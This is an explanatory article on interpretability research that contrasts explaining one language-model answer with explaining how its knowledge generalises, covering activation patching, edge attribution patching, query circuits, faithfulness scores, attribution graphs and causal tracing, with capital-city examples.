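# Explaining one answer of a language model and explaining how its knowledge carries over to new prompts

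## Two questions about the same answer

A large language model will almost certainly continue the words "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the piece that really came next more likely. The model's knowledge of capitals ends up somehow in these billions of numbers, without anyone programming it in. We can ask why this prompt led to this answer, which is a different question from what the model will produce when asked about Mongolia's capital, when given the wording "Capital of France:", or in the middle of a novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon.

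In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo argued on the web forum LessWrong that facts about the world explain and predict the model's output better than facts about its machinery. Nardo's main example was a scene from *Julius Caesar*, altered so that Caesar stays at home on the day of his murder. In Nardo's view, studying Shakespearean drama, Early Modern English and the politics of the late Roman Republic would help someone predict how GPT-4 continues the scene, while studying transformers, GPT-4's type of network, would not.

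The reasoning is that a network's training text, together with its architecture and training algorithm, determines what it outputs. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the training text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. As the loss falls, the model's probabilities approach those of the process that produced the text. In the limit, anyone who knows the regularities of the text knows the outputs, and since GPT-4's training text touches on nearly everything, knowing its regularities means knowing about the world. Nardo therefore advised taking a puzzling answer about organic chemistry to an organic chemist.

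On Nardo's view, the best explanation of why ChatGPT answers "Paris" is that Paris is the capital of France. The commenter skybrian, in *All of skybrian's Comments + Replies*, found this unsatisfying because it leaves many related questions open. Does the model get some capitals wrong, and why those? Since countries sometimes change their capital, does the model represent the fact as true only at certain times? What else can it do with the fact, and might knowing the capital of France help it answer a different question? An observer who knows the right answer can use it to predict the model's output only if the model makes no mistakes.

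Nardo's view has some merit. Another commenter, who had done interpretability research on small models, pointed out that only the larger GPT-2 models may be able to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". This is more likely because the fact is nearly useless for predicting the web pages in the training data, where American football comes up far more often, than because small models cannot hold facts. A researcher who looked only at the network, and not at the data, would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

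But the data is distinct from the world it describes. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, Murray Shanahan argued that giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" really means asking which words are most likely to follow them, given how words occur in public English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. The distinction usually makes no difference, but it matters when the question is about the capital of Kazakhstan. The government left Almaty in 1997 for a city that has since been called Akmola, Astana, Nur-Sultan and Astana again. Web pages from all those years still exist, so knowing today's capital is not enough to know what a model will answer.

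The claim about the limit is also weaker than it looks, because the loss is an average. Imagine a model that behaves normally on text resembling its training data, but puts 99% of its probability on one meaningless symbol whenever the text seems unlike that data. Suppose it does this by mistake at one in 100,000 places in the training text. At those places the normal prediction keeps a hundredth of its probability, so the loss there rises by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the average rises by 0.000046. Hardly anyone would notice, yet the model would output rubbish on unfamiliar prompts. The example is artificial (a commenter proposed a version of it in reply to Nardo), but the arithmetic is general. A low loss constrains a model's behaviour on in-distribution inputs, those like the ones in its training, much more than on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training inputs in some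 stated way.

Experiments on simpler systems suggest the same conclusion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes a result by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer to predict the motion of planets. Its predictions were highly accurate, but gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations, even with a model the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion pieces of training data. Gravity, which explains the planets' motion, would therefore be the wrong explanation of the model's predictions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that in the board game Othello, models accurately predict which moves the rules allow but do badly at inferring the overall arrangement of the pieces. It also reports a good match with the true state in a much simpler world with only two or three possible states, though the match worsened as the number of states grew.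 MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports researchers' conclusion that accurate predictions are not enough to establish that a model has an accurate picture of the world. None of these experiments concerns capitals, and a large language model may do better, but they show that a model can give many right answers without having the rule that an observer would naturally credit it with.

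### Two kinds of explanation

A *single-output explanation* is an account of why a model gave one particular answer to one particular prompt. A *generalising explanation* is an account that predicts a model's answers on prompts that nobody used to find it. The same account can be both. "Paris is the capital of France" is a single-output explanation, but it becomes a generalising one if it is read as "the model gives the true capital". It then predicts nearly two hundred answers, though it cannot predict the model's errors. Nardo conceded much of skybrian's point, saying that the best thing to learn for explaining behaviour across all prompts, rather than one, is the transformer architecture, because it determines which regularities such a network can pick up.

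An explanation can cover many inputs without helping anyone predict the model's answers to new ones. A table of a model's answers for every country covers all of them but doesn't help with a rewording or a follow-up question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations in ordinary language by how well people can use them to anticipate a model's outputs, and it scores generality and precision separately. Generality is how diverse the inputs are to which an explanation is relevant. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is relevant to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". Precision is whether people infer the right outputs from the explanation, and an explanation can score high on generality but low on precision.

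The number of answers someone studies also does not determine how widely their explanation applies. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, appeared to do sums by tapping his hoof. Someone who watched a single correct answer closely enough might have noticed that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner's posture changed at the right count. From that one answer, they could have predicted that Hans would fail when the questioner did not know the sum, or when Hans could not see the questioner. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested both predictions and found that Hans failed in both cases.

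For the opposite case, suppose someone collects a model's correct answers for the capitals of France, Japan, Egypt, Mexico and Russia, and summarizes them as "the model names the country's largest city". The summary fits all five answers but fails for Australia, where a model that answers correctly gives Canberra, and for Canada, Brazil and Turkey. Collecting more answers would have exposed the mistake only if they included a country whose capital isn't its largest city.

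Researchers in explainable AI have long distinguished local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour over a whole class of decisions. The best-known local methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on variations of one input, and SHAP, which divides the credit for one output among the features of the input.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from some twenty institutions, class local methods as work on why a model made a particular decision. They reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on how a model solved a general class of problems, and so define the field as the study of "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". The hypothesis behind this work is that networks generalise by handling different inputs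 with the same internal steps. Their standard for understanding a network requires using knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network better. A method that lets engineers change an answer reliably could therefore meet the standard without predicting much.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

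Explaining how a model's knowledge carries over to new prompts depends on what counts as a new prompt. A *relation* is the link that a fact states between a subject and an object, such as capital-of between France and Paris. A *request form* is one way of wording a prompt that asks for a fact. Compared with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a prompt can be new in at least four ways.

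| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | "Capital of France:" |
| The subject of the relation | "The capital of Mongolia is" |
| The fact, which follows from facts already learned | "The capital of the country in which Lyon lies is" |
| The context | "In 2031 the French government moved to Lyon for good. The capital of France is" |

Even rewording a prompt without changing the fact it calls for can stop a model from giving an answer it demonstrably knows. A new subject requires a different fact. Country-capital pairs follow no rule, so a model that knows the capital of France must learn separately that Mongolia's is Ulaanbaatar. An explanation of the answer about France can still carry over to Mongolia. It may correctly predict which parts of the network supply the answer, and at what stage, without predicting the name of the city.

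To answer the Lyon question, the model has to combine two facts, that Lyon is in France and that Paris is the capital of France, unless its training text already contained the combination. When the context changes, the stored fact may be the wrong output. Skybrian's question about capitals that move belongs partly here, since the current capital is the wrong answer to "In 1990 the capital of Kazakhstan was".

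A prompt that the researcher did not use to develop an explanation may still occur ten thousand times in the model's training text. Such a prompt is often new enough to test the explanation, but not to test what the model can work out from its knowledge. That second test requires a prompt the model was not trained on, and researchers usually cannot search the training data because many developers do not publish it. Even when the data is public, a search for an exact string misses paraphrases and translations. So when a model answers the Lyon question correctly, an outsider cannot tell whether it combined two facts or repeated a sentence from its training text.

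Fictional facts avoid this problem. A researcher invents a country and its capital, say Veldoria and Tressin, checks that the model does not already name Tressin as the capital, and trains it further on a handful of statements about them. Any other statement about Veldoria is then new to the model, and the researcher knows which facts it could have combined. The test is less realistic, however, because France appeared in countless documents throughout the model's training, while Veldoria appeared in only a few sentences at the end. A failure with Veldoria may reflect that difference in exposure as much as any limit on what the model can do with well-learned facts.

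### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of France is" typically makes five tokens, one per word, while a rare name such as "Ouagadougou" breaks into several. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

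Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head at the position of "is" computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors. If nearly all the weight is on "France", the head mostly brings over information from there. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) computes a new vector at each position from that position's vector alone. Its individual units are called neurons.

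Neither kind of component overwrites what is already there. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which is the vector that the transformer keeps at each token position. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer $l$ does this at position $i$:

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $a$ the summed output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. Because everything adds up, one can ask how much each component contributed to the final vector. It also means that a component in layer 9 can use what a component in layer 3 put there.

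After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token $t$ with logit $z_t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

so what matters is the difference between logits. If the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome" by 3, "Paris" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely.

*Patching* means replacing an internal value of the model with the value it takes on another prompt, to see whether the answer changes. For capitals it might go like this:

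1. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The capital of France is", but at one chosen place, for example the residual stream at the country's position after layer 5, put in the value saved from the Italy prompt.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual and compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".

Let $d$ be the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". A common way to express the effect is the fraction

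$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{France}}}{d_{\text{Italy}} - d_{\text{France}}}$$

which is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of changing the country in the prompt. If $d$ is −4 on the France prompt, 5 on the Italy prompt and 3.2 after patching, the fraction is 7.2/9, or 0.8, and the model now answers "Rome".

The pair of prompts determines what patching can detect. The France and Italy prompts both contain the word "capital", so exchanging values between them cannot show where the network handles the relation. A researcher who wants to find that place needs prompts that differ in the relation, such as "The capital of France is" and "The language of France is". If exchanging a value changes the answer, this shows only that the value at that place matters for this pair, not what the value represents or whether the same place matters for Mongolia.

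Researchers who have found several such places try to assemble them into a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. They usually test it by replacing the outputs of all other components with values that carry no information about the particular prompt, and comparing the resulting output with that of the whole model. *Faithfulness* is how closely the two outputs match. Researchers cannot try every subset, because even the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, has about $10^{47}$ possible subsets of these components, not counting choices of connections.

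The choice of units is open to dispute. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span multiple layers, so a circuit drawn in terms of heads and MLPs may divide the computation in the wrong places. The choice of prompts also matters, because a circuit found on the France prompt alone explains only a single output, however many components it contains. To count as a generalising explanation, it has to reproduce the model's answers for other countries and other wordings.

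## Tracing a single answer through the network

When a model advises a surgeon to operate, the surgeon wants to know what the advice about this patient is based on. Knowing that the model is right about most patients, or that it usually relies on the symptoms, is of limited use if this time it relied on a stray detail in the notes. Similarly, an investigator asks why a self-driving car took one wrong action, and a person refused a loan asks why the bank refused that application. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the medical and driving cases to argue that most research on circuits answers a different question. That research finds the components that supply a single skill on average across a set of prompts that all exercise it. Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind the answer to one prompt, which they call a *query circuit*.

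A researcher explaining one answer has less to cover, because the explanation doesn't have to account for the model's answers to other prompts. But as in any patching experiment, the researcher first has to choose what to compare the answer with.

### Scoring the connections

Researchers developed many of the methods on a task called *indirect object identification* (IOI). The model reads a sentence in which two people, say Amy and Laura, get a snack. The sentence breaks off after "Laura decided to give it to", and the model should continue with "Amy", the name that occurs only once. The answer is a single token, and researchers can make as many more examples as they need by swapping in other names.

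Wu and Barez treat the transformer as a set of attention heads and MLPs joined by connections, or edges. Each connection runs from one component to a later one that reads its output, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can alter a single connection. To alter the one from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 9, the researcher subtracts the layer-3 head's output from the layer-9 head's input and adds the layer-3 head's output from another prompt. All other components still read the original output.

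Scoring a connection means patching it alone, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt $q$ and record its performance $L$, for example the logit of "Amy" minus the logit of "Laura".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt $q'$, which lacks the cue that determines the answer. In the snack sentence, Wu and Barez replace the second "Laura" with "Nicholas", so that Amy and Laura are equally good recipients.
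3. Run the original prompt again, but let one connection carry its value $e'$ from the corrupted run instead of its original value $e$.
4. Record how far $L$ falls.

Counting a fall as positive, the score is

$$a_e = L(M(q)) - L(M(q \mid e \leftarrow e'))$$

where $M$ is the model. With the France and Italy prompts, and $L$ as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", a connection gets a high score if it carries something that distinguishes the two countries and that the answer depends on.

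With multiple-choice questions, it is easy to pick a corrupted prompt that tests the wrong thing. Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so connections that relate the question to the options get the high scores. The MIB benchmark instead keeps the question and relabels the options from (A), (B), (C), (D) to (1), (2), (3), (4). Wu and Barez point out that the resulting circuits consist mostly of connections that match labels. Such a circuit would show a surgeon how the model found the letter A, but not the medical reasons for the answer.

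Scoring every connection this way is slow, because each one needs its own run of the model. ACDC, a program that automates the procedure, took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, to find a circuit for one IOI sentence in GPT-2 Large. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, takes under ten seconds. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast $L$ changes as an internal value changes slightly. One backward pass, the same computation that training relies on, gives the gradient for all connections at once. Multiplying it by the size of the swap gives an estimate of the effect:

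$$\hat{a}_e = (e - e')^\top \, \nabla_e L$$

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for whole components and notes that it takes one line of code. Syed and colleagues were surprised to find that the estimate identified circuits better than ACDC, which performs the actual swaps.

The estimate fails where the effect levels off. Suppose $L = \min(e, 1)$, so $L$ rises with the value $e$ until $e$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. On the original prompt $e$ is 3, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0, so the swap lowers $L$ from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $e = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives $3 \times 0 = 0$ even though the answer depends on this connection.

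Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a remedy in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which they called EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over the whole way from the corrupted prompt to the original. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards. The average is 1/3, and $3 \times 1/3 = 1$ is the true drop. In a real network, the method blends the vectors $z$ and $z'$ into which the network turns the tokens of the two prompts, and takes $m$ steps:

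$$\hat{a}_e = (e - e')^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Wu and Barez use 20 steps. A blend halfway between "France" and "Italy" corresponds to no word, but the network can process it like any other vector. Blending requires the two prompts to line up, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists an aligned corrupted prompt as a requirement of both EAP and EAP-IG. "France" and "Italy" are easy to align, but "Burkina Faso" must be paired with a name that has the same number of tokens, and a page of a patient's notes may have no natural counterpart.

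The researcher then keeps the $N$ highest-scoring connections as the circuit. All other connections carry the values they had on the corrupted prompt.

### Checking the circuit against the model

The usual measure of faithfulness is the *normalised faithfulness score* (NFS). It compares the performance of the circuit $C$ with that of the whole model on both prompts:

$$\text{NFS} = \frac{L(C(q)) - L(M(q'))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}$$

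A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. The score mostly stays between 0 and 1 on IOI, but Wu and Barez found that it works poorly on ordinary questions. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 386,713 connections, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

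On one marketing question, $L$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The model scores −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while a circuit of 5,000 connections scores 0.10. This gives

$$\text{NFS} = \frac{0.10 - (-0.16)}{-0.04 - (-0.16)} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.2$$

(Wu and Barez report 2.15, calculated from unrounded inputs.) The circuit favours the correct option and the model doesn't, so the circuit cannot explain why the model got the question wrong. Anyone who read the score as a percentage would wrongly conclude that the circuit recovers more than 200% of the model's performance.

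Wu and Barez therefore propose *normalised deviation faithfulness* (NDF), which penalises any departure from the model's own performance, upwards or downwards, and stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\!\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Here the circuit differs from the model by 0.14. Dividing this by 0.12 gives about 1.2, which the formula caps at 1, so the NDF is 0.

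NDF is a clear improvement for explaining mistakes, but it still uses the corrupted prompt as its baseline, which can make the result hard to interpret. On another marketing question, the model scored 0.17 with the question and 0.39 without it. A circuit with 250,000 connections, about 65% of the network, scored 0.09 and received an NDF of 0.68. It is unclear what 68% means here, because including the question lowered the model's score. Both measures also reduce the model's behaviour to one number. If $L$ compares only "Paris" with "Rome", a circuit can match the model's value of $L$ perfectly while giving most of its probability to "the". Researchers can guard against this by comparing the full probability distributions, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* shows how to score connections by their effect on that comparison.

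### When another sentence finds the better circuit

Wu and Barez found that circuits built from single IOI sentences recovered less of GPT-2 Small's performance than one circuit for the whole task, built from scores averaged over the dataset. With each circuit limited to 1,000 connections, about 3% of the network, the single-sentence circuits recovered less than 50% on average, and the task-wide circuit recovered roughly 65%. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the task-wide one concerns overall performance, where too strong a preference on one sentence can offset too weak a preference on another. Still, the method clearly did not benefit from concentrating on one sentence.

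EAP-IG did much worse on exam questions. For astronomy questions from MMLU, it needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, before its circuits beat randomly chosen ones. Averaging over more steps did not help.

Wu and Barez attribute this to two weaknesses in the scores. Gradients are noisy, so a connection that carries irrelevant information can still receive a moderate score. These errors average out over many sentences but not on a single one. The scores also measure each connection separately. Suppose two connections both carry the information that France is the country in question. Swapping either one changes little, because the other still supplies the information. Both therefore score low, and the circuit fails because it includes neither.

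The scores for a single sentence are therefore good enough to separate important regions of the network from unimportant ones, but too rough to select exactly the right few thousand connections. Rewording the sentence changes the scores slightly, so in the example, one of the two duplicate connections may score higher and make it into the circuit. Wu and Barez's *best-of-N* method scores the connections on the original question and nine paraphrases, builds a circuit from each of the ten sets of scores, tests each circuit on the original question and keeps the most faithful one.

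The results improved a great deal. On MMLU questions, circuits with 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the network, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG needed 200,000 connections, more than half of the network, to do as well using only the original question. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 connections reached 0.4, a score that circuits found from the original question alone did not reach even with 300,000. Random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on such questions, so 0.6 is closer to chance than it looks. They score above zero because even a corrupted question leaves the model with some preference among the options.

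Part of the gain comes from having ten attempts. The circuit is selected using the same question and the same measure as the final score, and a single number is a weak test of a choice of 5,000 connections. Wu and Barez checked whether luck alone could explain the result, and found that the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. Adding random noise to the original scores, or replacing some of the circuit's connections at random, also produced some small faithful circuits for astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. So a good circuit seems to lie close to the one the original scores indicate, and paraphrases are useful in large part as a way to search around that original circuit.

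For indirect object identification (IOI), the "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset, with different names. If a circuit found on one of them reproduces the model's answer on the sentence being explained, it has carried over to a new subject, which is a stronger result than carrying over to a rewording of the same sentence.

For one randomly chosen IOI sentence, Wu and Barez compared the sentence's own circuit, the task-wide circuit and five circuits from other sentences, each with 500 connections. All seven shared 66 connections, which suggests a common core, and five further sentences also showed substantial overlap. But 23 connections were in the other six circuits and not in the sentence's own, so someone who traced that sentence alone would have concluded that these connections played no part. In general, 30–50% of the connections in a single-sentence circuit also belonged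 to the task-wide circuit. The rest may be specific to the sentence or may be noise, and a single trace is not enough to tell which.

There is some evidence that more faithful circuits are also more useful. Wu and Barez took 32 sentences like "The doctor said that", after which GPT-2 Small gives the pronoun of one gender a much higher probability than the other. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a vector into many *features*, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing, to find out what the components in a circuit were carrying. They then switched off the features related to gender. This reduced the gap between the logits of the two pronouns by 0.81 in the most faithful of ten circuits and by 0.23 in the least faithful. Even with the better circuits, however, the gap in probability fell by only 0.06 from an average of 0.54, so most of the bias remained.

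All of this applies to one output token. "Paris" is a single token, but a query circuit for "Ouagadougou" would explain only how the model produced the first fragment of the name.

### Attribution graphs

A query circuit identifies which heads and MLPs matter for an answer, but not what they do. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that starts from features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

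The method begins with a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Its features take the place of neurons. A feature in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and can add to the MLP outputs of its own and all later layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

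Here $a$ is the features' activity, JumpReLU sets activity below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output in layer $\ell$. Training reduces the imitation's error and penalises activity, so few features are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and the output tokens it makes more likely.

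Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*, an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on easier prompts.

To study one prompt, they turn this into a *local* replacement model. They add the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as error terms, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly. Because the error terms would correct the output of any transcoder, however bad, the match is no evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a tangent, which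 agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Everything between the features is now linear, so the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Dallas" feature has activity 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. The *attribution graph* has the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs as nodes, and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

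Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state in which Dallas lies. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" with a probability of 98%. The model could have memorised the sentence, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital. In the graph, Dallas features activate a group of features for Texas-related things. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also has an arrow directly from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin", which looks like a memorised shortcut. This evidence suggests that the model used both memorisation and the intermediate step through Texas.

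The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

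Replacing the Texas features with those of another place gave the most specific results. Lindsey and colleagues found California features by running a prompt with "the state containing Oakland". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to minus twice their normal activity, and switched on the California features. They did the same with four other places.

| Features replacing Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
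|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Almost any large disturbance can break an answer, but one that produces "Victoria" is hard to explain unless the model uses something like "which place is it?" as an intermediate step. The results also suggest that the remaining steps can work for places other than Texas. However, places that weren't American states needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that they fit less naturally into the mechanism. The swaps also don't show how much the shortcut contributes. Pushing the Texas features to a negative value does more than remove them, so the model might well have answered "Austin" if they had been absent.

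Later work has made it easier to test more than a few such prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations, replicated and extended the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes 100 prompts of the Dallas type, half about American states and half about other countries, each with the intermediate step that its graph should contain. *ADAG* (2026) presents an automatic way of grouping and labelling features. When researchers altered one group at a time on a Dallas prompt, the probability of "Austin" stayed above 99% for most groups, including one labelled "state capital names", but fell to 1.0% and 2.6% for two others. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on a group, so each group needs its own test.

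### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved from "Dallas", but not why the head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the missing part is the main thing to explain. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chooses (B), 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B next to the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. A later extension of the method also traces attention weights back to features, which partly fills this gap. The limitation affects query circuits less, because they include the inputs that determine where each head attends.

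The error terms are another gap, because they influence other nodes but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had made the model refuse. The graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on features that something else has switched off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default and which familiar names suppress. If the model named a capital for an invented country, it might be because these features failed to activate, and an ordinary graph would not show them.

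A transcoder can also reach the right values by a different route than the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tried the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but in the longer graph the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. If the real model does this, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model gets from a capital to its country.

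Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement and the real model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and were worse for the size of the effects than for their direction. Arrows in a graph are therefore more trustworthy when they span only a few layers, and the final answer is the most important thing to check.

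The replacement is also specific to one version of the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a model and built graphs with the transcoder trained before the change. On prompts about the changed fact, in the original wording or another, the share of influence traceable through features all the way back to the prompt fell by a median of about 0.3 across the tests. It hardly changed for neighbouring facts. If a developer taught a model that France had moved its capital to Lyon, the old transcoder would presumably still work for Mongolia but fail for France, where someone would most want to use it.

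### From this prompt to the next

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples, which they call "existence proofs", establish little beyond the prompts they studied. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that also process images and has the same restriction, because the linear description holds only around the one prompt. Human experts derive the final circuit from the resulting graph.

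Comparing graphs from several prompts can show that a mechanism recurs, but it will probably miss some cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model produces the word, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore share no features even when the model does essentially the same thing on both prompts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the generality they find as a lower bound.

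If every test of the Dallas graph had come out perfectly, a researcher could say that on this prompt the model uses something that works like "Texas" to reach "Austin", and could predict what it would answer if someone altered the features involved. They could also reasonably guess that California features would play the same part for Oakland. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph to check, and the guess was right. The Dallas graph doesn't show whether the model knows the capital of Burkina Faso. The shortcut could also be missing for a less famous city, or supply the whole answer for a more famous one.

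One example is also weak evidence of how common a mechanism is. If someone had drawn the Dallas prompt at random from a large set and found the two-step route, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model uses it on at least 5% of the set. To raise that 5% to 95%, they would need to find the route in all of 59 random prompts. Lindsey and colleagues did not choose their prompts at random, so even the 5% doesn't strictly follow.

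A single trace is much better at refuting general claims than at establishing them. Suppose a trace shows, and interventions confirm, that the model recommended surgery because of a stray detail in the notes. Then its recommendations don't always rest on the symptoms, and the surgeon has a reason to distrust this one and check others. If the trace shows instead that this recommendation rested on the symptoms, the surgeon still needs to check the recommendation for the next patient.

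## How a model turns a country into its capital

To find out whether a model gets from France to Paris the same way it gets from Mongolia to Ulaanbaatar, researchers run the same intervention on hundreds of facts and look for effects that recur. Most of the early experiments used two models that are small by today's standards, GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

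These experiments suggest that the model processes "The capital of France is" in three steps. Early layers gather facts about France in the vector at "France". Attention moves information about the relation, "capital of", to the last position, "is". In later layers, attention heads at "is" then extract "Paris" from the vector at "France".

### Causal tracing

The first step goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced a method called *causal tracing*. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts:

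1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model can hardly tell which subject the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set one vector, at one position and layer, back to its clean value.

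Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ be the probability of the right answer in the three runs, where $h$ is the restored vector. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. In "Burkina Faso", that token is the end of "Faso", the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. Restoring vectors just before the output also had a strong effect, as expected.

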